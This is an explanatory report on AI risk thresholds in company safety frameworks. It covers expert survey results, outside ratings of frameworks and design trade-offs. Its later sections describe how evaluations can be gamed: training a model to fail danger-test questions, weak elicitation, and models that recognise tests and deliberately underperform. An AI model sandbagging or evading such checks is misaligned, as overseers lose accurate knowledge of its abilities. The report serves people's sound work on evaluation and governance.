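| 80% | 5.0 | 0.1 | $500 million | $506 million |
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.0 | $159 million | $261 million |
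| 70% | 0.2 | 14 | $26 million | $737 million |
| 65% | 0.01 | 45 | $10 million | $2.25 billion |

With the alert at 80%, the company misses half of the dangerous models, because measurement error pushes a score down as often as up. Lowering the alert to 65% catches nearly all of them but also flags half of the harmless models. Those false alarms are acceptable if each one leads to a review, but far too disruptive if each one leads to a halt. Of these four scores, 65% best balances missed dangerous models against false alarms when an alert triggers a review, and 75% does so when it triggers a halt.

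The right halting line also depends on how much harm a miss would cause. If each miss caused $1 billion of harm instead of $100 million, the company should lower its line to 70%. People who agree about the test may therefore still disagree about where the line belongs because they disagree about how bad a miss would be.

Making the test more accurate would help more than any change to the alert threshold. If the company halved the measurement error and set the alert at 72.5%, it would miss about one in 740 dangerous models and flag about one in 740 harmless ones.

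No company can calculate where to draw its own line this way, since nobody knows what share of models is dangerous or how much harm a miss would do, but the example helps explain how companies behave. Google has repeatedly reported cyber alerts, each of which requires an assessment and some safeguards. At Anthropic, where crossing one of the higher thresholds could have meant pausing for years, Karnofsky described enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the threshold.

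### What 166 experts wanted

The broadest evidence on how to design thresholds comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and partners. In autumn 2024, they invited 268 members of an expert network run by the OECD (an intergovernmental economic body) and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though only about 115 answered the later questions. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

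| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should scrutinise a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
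| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts rejected company control more firmly than anything else in the survey, yet companies set at least some of the limits in seven of the nine cases above. Their views on what should happen when a system exceeds a risk threshold fit the idea of a caution threshold well. They strongly favoured a closer look but had no collective opinion on an automatic ban, mainly because they didn't trust current estimates of risk.

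These averages are a rough guide. Schuett and colleagues did not ask in their survey whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that this may have implied that thresholds are suitable. Some participants questioned their suitability anyway.

### Fixed or adjustable, public or private

A fixed threshold prevents a company from moving it after seeing an awkward result, as Google could under its current framework. But models become too capable for existing tests, and a threshold that every model passes is no longer informative. All twelve company policies that METR compared provide for updates. The experts wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47). Schuett and colleagues used the term to mean frequently updated, but they acknowledge that respondents could have taken it to mean the opposite, a threshold that survives technical change.

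*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. Nothing shows that the result caused the change, but a reader of the final version would not learn that the model had exceeded the draft thresholds. A company could keep most of the benefits of both designs by applying a new threshold only to models it hasn't begun to test.

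Publishing a threshold lets outsiders check it, but the American laws give companies a reason to leave precise promises out of their official frameworks. Publishing the test is riskier because developers can train on the questions, and biology questions may be dangerous. A company can publish the passing score and keep the questions secret.

The experts also wanted companies to tell their board (1.20), an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04) when a model exceeds a capability threshold. They were less supportive of announcing the breach publicly (0.81). Respondents from the private sector were much less supportive of telling a public body than other respondents were (0.50 against 1.33). That gap matters because a public body is the obvious place to send a warning that is too sensitive to publish.

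### Numbers, descriptions and several lines

The experts gave numerical thresholds only lukewarm support, and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed. This is surprising because people often criticise company thresholds for being vague. One reason for doubt is that a numerical threshold has to be based on a risk model, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on how to build one. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use methods that assume people can list the ways a system might fail, which is hard to do for an AI model that can attempt almost any task.

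Even a simple risk model can be badly wrong if it assumes that the stages of an attack are independent. If each stage of a two-stage attack succeeds in 10% of attempts and the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time. But a group skilled enough to finish the first stage might complete the second in 50% of attempts, which raises the overall figure to 5%. A threshold that assumed independence would then permit five times the intended risk. Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian networks, which can represent such links in a diagram of events with a probability attached to each connection. Experts must still supply the probabilities, which they struggle to estimate well.

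A numerical threshold also helps only if people can measure what it refers to. Anthropic's AI research threshold is a precise ratio, but METR's estimates fell on both sides of it. A clear description, such as "finds unknown flaws in a well-defended browser", may settle more arguments than a ratio nobody can measure precisely. Numbers work best for test scores and deadlines, where a breach is easy to see.

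The case for several lines is stronger. In the worked example above, the best place for a review was ten points below the best place for a halt, so a company with a single line would have to put one of them in the wrong place. The experts also disagreed with a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and favoured several tiers of capability thresholds (0.90), though they were less sure how many tiers of risk there should be. However, each extra line creates another boundary to argue over, such as the one between Google's "significant" and "severe" harm.

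### How outside raters score company thresholds

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the frameworks of twelve companies at the end of 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A practice that a framework didn't mention scored 0%, one it addressed moderately well scored 50%, and an exemplary one scored 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

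Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most frameworks could improve a great deal by adopting practices that other companies already use.

Thresholds belong mainly to risk analysis and evaluation, the group where even this composite of best practices reached only 39%. Stelling and colleagues gave several reasons:

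- No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.
- Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".
- No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.
- No company showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk acceptable once a model crossed a threshold.

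All twelve also scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, which matters because a threshold protects only against dangers that somebody has identified.

The Future of Life Institute published a newer rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Reviewers from a panel of seven experts graded nine companies' frameworks on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the nine companies had published a framework.

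| Company | Overall score, 2025 | Risk analysis and evaluation, 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |

Two companies with no published framework, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, received a D−, just below xAI. The institute's reviewers again found that thresholds were rarely numerical, so the public had little chance to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

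The two ratings agree on much, but they aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this part of the index, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI ranked third in its 2025 rating. It also based its criteria on a risk management scheme that its own staff had proposed. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

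A bigger limitation of the 2025 scores is that they measure what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything. Meta may be an example. The Future of Life Institute judged in the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that Meta's trigger for safeguards was too high. Meta had promised to stop development if safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the promise might never apply if a rival's model enabled the same threat.

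A good score doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promises, either. Anthropic had the highest score in 2025 and dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Google scored poorly partly because its framework often uses the word "may", but the company put safeguards on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think before it knew whether the model needed them.

Five of the nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered the institute's 2026 questionnaire. Their best defence of vague thresholds is that the science can't yet support a number, which is the reason Anthropic gave when it dropped the 6x buffer. SaferAI partly accepts this, since it calls its benchmark aspirational and thinks methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. The defence works less well for governance, because a company doesn't need better science to name the person who can stop a release. In that area,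 the best practices combined scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%.

### Gaming the test

Every AI threshold depends on a proxy, and people who have a stake in a proxy tend to manipulate it. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The experts in the Oxford survey agreed that it applies to AI thresholds (1.20) and agreed even more strongly that companies may play down risks to stay under them (1.44).

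Gaming a danger test means getting a low score. A model that correctly answers 136 of the 200 questions on the biology test scores 68%, which sets off the alert at 65%. If engineers train it to fail ten of the questions it can answer, it scores 63% and avoids the alert, though it knows as much biology as before. Testers can get the same result less deliberately by giving the model fewer attempts or worse tools. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared cover elicitation, which is how testers draw out a model's full abilities.

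The best defence is for an outsider to keep a second, secret set of questions. The doctored model would still score about 68% on those, and the five-point gap would suggest tampering. This explains why experts rank outside verification first. It works only if the outsider has good tools and can test the model without its refusals, and companies have so far granted that access voluntarily.

Companies are probably also less inclined to game a low threshold that triggers only a three-week review than a high one that stops a launch, because they gain little by cheating to avoid the review.

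### Risk below the line

A threshold at 65% treats models that score 64% and 66% very differently, although they are almost equally dangerous. This problem becomes more serious when there are many models. Suppose a company's limit corresponds to 0.1 expected serious accidents a year, and a model just under the alert adds 0.02. Ten such models from ten companies add 0.2, twice the limit for any one of them, and no company has held a review because no model reached the alert.

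Adding up the risks from individual models doesn't always give the right total. A terrorist who has one helpful chatbot gains little from nine more like it, so the risk of a weapons attack grows much more slowly than the number of models. This is less true of accidents, which can happen wherever a model is running. Addition also misses dangers that arise between models, such as collusion.

The American noise rule deals with a similar problem by adding up a worker's exposures over a shift. A regulator could in principle do the same for AI models, but it would need a common unit of risk, which test scores don't provide. No single company could do it, because each sees only its own models.

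Other designs would address part of the problem. In the public consultation, 14 participants suggested thresholds based on how a system is deployed or how many people it reaches. A model that scored 60% could get a review when it passed 100 million users. The surveyed experts also supported ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule from industrial safety (0.90). A developer would have to add every safeguard whose cost wasn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit whenever the risk fell between the level that everyone accepts and the level that nobody should. That duty would apply to the model at 64% as well as the one at 66%, though someone would have to judge what is grossly disproportionate.

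### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested might hide what it can do. If a model with a true level of 74% recognises half of the biology questions as part of a test and deliberately gets only 40% of those right, it scores 57%, eight points below the alert. A longer test would give the same result. A larger safety buffer helps little, because nobody knows how much ability the model is holding back.

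Testers can look for the problem directly, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon. They can disguise some questions as ordinary work and compare the scores, or train the model on the task and see whether its score rises more than practice should explain. These checks become less reliable as models get better at spotting the disguise.

A developer that can't trust a low score can still treat the model as over the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 when the tests became ambiguous. This is the safest reply to the objection, and it keeps the burden of proof on the developer. But if every new model recognises tests, all of them will count as over the threshold, and it will no longer separate the models that need safeguards from those that don't.

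Developers could rely less on tests and more on monitoring models in use, but monitoring is getting harder too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models and reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An automatic stop such as OpenAI's doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning, but it covers only the actions that engineers thought to forbid.
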